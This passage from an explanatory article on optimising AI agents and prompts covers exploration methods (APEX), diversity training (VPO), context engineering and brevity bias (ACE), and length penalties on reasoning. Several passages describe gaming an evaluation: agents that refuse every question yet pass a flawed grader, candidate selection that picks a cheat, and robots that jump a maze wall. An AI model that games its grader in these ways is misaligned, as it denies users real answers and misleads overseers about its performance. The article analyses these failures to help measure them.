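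APEX, the system that Li and colleagues built in response, keeps a map of subgoals and adds options that the agent has noticed but never pursued. It chooses among the subgoals by their average reward and how uncertain it is about them. On nine games, APEX had the highest average score over the last five of 50 attempts. It scored 103.4 in Deephome, against 56.8 for the best alternative, but in Detective it led by only 322 to 314. So exploration also raised the average once the agent had found something better to repeat.

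APEX's exploration had to be selective. When Li and colleagues replaced its uncertainty-based choice of subgoal with one that is sometimes random, its score in Zork1 fell from 73.0 to 48.0, below Reflexion's 59.8. Selective exploration added little to the cost, with model fees on 812 web tasks of $318 for APEX and $306 for Reflexion. APEX has no population and no diversity penalty, so its results show the value of trying new strategies but don't show whether penalising similar agents helps.

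*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a closer test for evolutionary search, in which Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues trained models to supply varied candidates. Their method, VPO, splits the reward into parts, such as whether a program passes each of several tests. The model writes three answers together. VPO then draws random weights for the parts, scores the set by its best answer under those weights, and averages over many draws. Repeating an answer adds nothing to the score, but answers with different strengths help the set do well under more of the weightings. The researchers compared VPO with ordinary GRPO training, which used one fixed weighting.

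| Task | GRPO, best of 3 | VPO, best of 3 | GRPO, best of 30 | VPO, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading several documents | 0.711 | 0.742 | 0.728 | 0.832 |
| Chains of reasoning | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.236 | 0.279 |
| Maze with conflicting rewards | 0.432 | 0.512 | 0.432 | 0.593 |
| Calling software tools | 0.921 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.952 |

On tool use, VPO did worse than GRPO with three candidates and better with 30. The GRPO models gained almost nothing from the 27 extra attempts because their answers were so alike. On a set of programming problems, GRPO was better with one attempt, but VPO overtook it with more. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that VPO gives up single-attempt accuracy for better results over many attempts. They also ran both models inside OpenEvolve on 32 hard problems that neither had solved with 30 candidates. Over 200 iterations, the VPO model kept solving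 new problems after the GRPO model had levelled off.

Variety alone did not produce these gains. On the reading task, a model trained to write three answers under one fixed weighting earned more varied rewards than VPO, but its best-of-30 score was 0.633, below GRPO's. VPO also did no better than the alternatives on a task where the parts of the reward nearly always agreed. In the maze, every training method lowered the best-of-30 score, which was 0.714 for the untrained model.

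A varied agent can also help when circumstances change. Fu and colleagues took household tasks with more than one known solution and either forbade the agent to use certain places or made them unavailable. Without these obstacles, the varied agent succeeded slightly less often than the standard one (97.5 per cent against 99.2). It succeeded more often when places were forbidden (85.4 against 77.1) or unavailable (85.4 against 77.9). The varied agent is therefore the better choice if such obstacles affect more than about a sixth of tasks. This estimate favours the varied agent, because every task in the test had an alternative solution.

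Best-of-many scores are useful only to someone who can recognise the best answer. A customer who contacts support normally receives one reply, so the company would need a reliable check to choose it from ten candidates. If the check is flawed, generating more candidates increases the chance of picking a cheat, just as adding runs does in transaction scheduling.

### What shorter prompts leave out

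Prompts can shrink even without a length limit. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one form of this, *brevity bias*, as the tendency of repeated optimisation to produce short, generic instructions. It cites work on writing software tests in which the search kept returning near-copies of one sentence, which asked for tests to check that methods behave as expected. Such an instruction omits the details that make a task difficult, like how a particular tool fails. The support company's prompt might lose the rule that sale items have a shorter refund period.

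Zhang and colleagues also observed the problem occur suddenly in an agent that rewrites its whole set of notes after each task on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing code. After 60 steps, the notes had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved without notes.

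ACE stores separate entries and adds or edits them one at a time. On AppWorld it averaged 59.4 per cent, compared with 46.4 for GEPA, which favours short prompts, and 42.4 for the unmodified agent. Length was not the only difference, as ACE also has a separate step for analysing mistakes and goes over the training tasks several times, but it still scored 55.1 without those two features. Long prompts were less expensive than their size suggests because the model provider could reuse 92 per cent of the input tokens from a cache, which cut the charge for input by 83 per cent.

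Longer notes can reduce performance when the agent has no reliable feedback. On a financial labelling task without correct answers to learn from, ACE lowered accuracy to 67.3 per cent, from 70.7 per cent for the unmodified model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ACE scored 8.4 in Deephome, half the score of the agent without memory. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need only a short instruction or a single reusable rule.

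Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) tested an explicit length penalty in *CAPO*. CAPO evolves prompts, including worked examples, and subtracts the penalty from each prompt's accuracy. They ran it with and without the penalty, and also without worked examples, on sorting news articles by topic and on school mathematics problems.

| Version | News: accuracy | News: prompt tokens | Maths: accuracy | Maths: prompt tokens |
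|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.8% | 481 | 73.7% | 110 |
| No length penalty | 89.3% | 297 | 74.9% | 128 |
| No worked examples | 89.0% | 94 | 59.2% | 74 |

The penalty lowered scores by at most 1.2 points, which is within the variation between runs, but it did not reliably shorten the best prompt. On news articles, the winning prompts were longer with the penalty than without it. Prompts did become shorter on average as the search went on. Testing prompts used 97 per cent of the input tokens, so shorter prompts leave more tokens for further rounds of search.

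Removing the worked examples shortened the news prompt by four-fifths with no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, it shortened the prompt by 36 tokens and lowered accuracy by 14.5 points. No single word limit on prompts would have suited both tasks.

### One limit for easy and hard questions

Answers raise the same difficulty, and *PACE* (2026) derives it mathematically for models that write out their reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, every token costs α, and an empty wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer of *L* tokens is then worth giving only if

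1 − α*L* > 0, so α < 1/*L*

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an empty answer earns 0, and each token subtracts α. Answering an easy question that needs 200 tokens then beats leaving it empty only if α is below 0.005, and for a hard question that needs 4,000 tokens, α must be below 0.00025. At that lower rate, padding the easy answer to twice its length lowers its score by only 0.05. A fixed penalty therefore either makes an empty answer the best response to hard questions or does little to discourage padding on easy ones.

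The true ceiling on α is even lower, because long answers to hard questions are often wrong. If the model succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts and is penalised for every token whether or not it succeeds, its average reward is *p* − α*L*, which is positive only if α is below *p*/*L*. At a success rate of 20 per cent, the ceiling for the hard question falls to 0.00005.

Experiments on reasoning length fit this account. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters could still answer school mathematics problems correctly with its reasoning cut by 90 per cent. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, for which the same problems are harder, shortened its reasoning much less. According to the paper, accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. A small cut that seems harmless in a test therefore doesn't show that a slightly larger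 one is safe.

An upper limit may also shorten answers to the wrong questions. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports that models wrote much shorter answers to problems they never solved than to those they solved a fifth of the time, and attributes this to overconfidence. Its method rewards longer answers on hard problems and shorter ones on easy problems, with the strongest pressure for short answers where the model is most often right.

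Several methods set the length penalty for each question by its *solve rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) does this during training, so nobody has to label the questions by difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises an answer only when it comes near the maximum length. For a correct answer, the penalty is proportional to the solve rate raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, a long correct answer to a question solved 10 per cent of the time receives a ninth of the penalty it would receive at 90 per cent. Wrong answers incur the penalty at a fixed rate, and an answer that reaches the maximum without finishing receives the full penalty, so the model cannot gain by writing until it runs out of space.

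An evolving population could provide solve rates without extra test runs, because many agents already answer each question. But the rates are accurate only if the grader is. The support company's original grader passes 90 per cent of refusals, so once refusers had spread, nearly every question would look easy, and the length penalty would be strictest where honest agents need more words.

A length penalty can reduce accuracy even when it applies only to correct answers, which seems safer because a wrong answer then gains nothing by being short. In *Learning When to Stop* (2025), a model that reasons in internal steps instead of words sometimes lost accuracy by reasoning less under such a penalty. Within each group of attempts, shorter correct answers gained reward and longer correct ones lost the same total, so only better accuracy could raise the group's reward.

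A length rule that adjusts the reward only for correct answers can still favour short, less accurate attempts. Suppose long attempts are right 90 per cent of the time and short ones 60 per cent, and a correct answer earns 1 + δ if short and 1 − δ if long. Long attempts then average 0.9(1 − δ) and short ones 0.6(1 + δ), so short attempts earn more whenever δ exceeds 0.2. Conditioning on correctness removes the reward for empty answers, but the adjustment must stay small compared with the accuracy gained from extra reasoning.

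### Measuring the cost fairly

A fair comparison requires equal token budgets. Zehle and colleagues gave CAPO and two rival methods 5 million input tokens each. Matching budgets was harder for Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues because VPO writes three answers per attempt, so they gave GRPO three times as many attempts on the reading task. GRPO's best-of-three score rose from 0.741 to 0.763, still below VPO's 0.779 in the same set of runs.

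The final test also needs questions that the search has not used. Zehle and colleagues evolved prompts on 300 examples and tested the winners on 500 others. With only three runs of each version, they would still miss a moderate loss of performance. On mathematics, the length penalty made a difference of 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a true loss of five points would be compatible with the result.

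Above all, performance has to be measured separately from the fitness used to select the agents. Templier and colleagues also ran a task in which a four-legged robot must get through a maze. The evolution strategy scored higher than MAP-Elites (−3,575 against −5,064), but the evolution strategy and JEDi had found robots that jump over the wall. If the designer wanted a robot that can navigate, part of that gap comes from this loophole rather than from diversity reducing performance.

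The same mistake could make a successful defence appear to harm performance. Suppose that without a penalty, the support company's search returns an agent that refuses every question and scores 0.9, and with a penalty it returns an honest agent that scores 0.75. Fitness has fallen by 0.15, but the share of questions answered correctly has risen from zero to 75 per cent.
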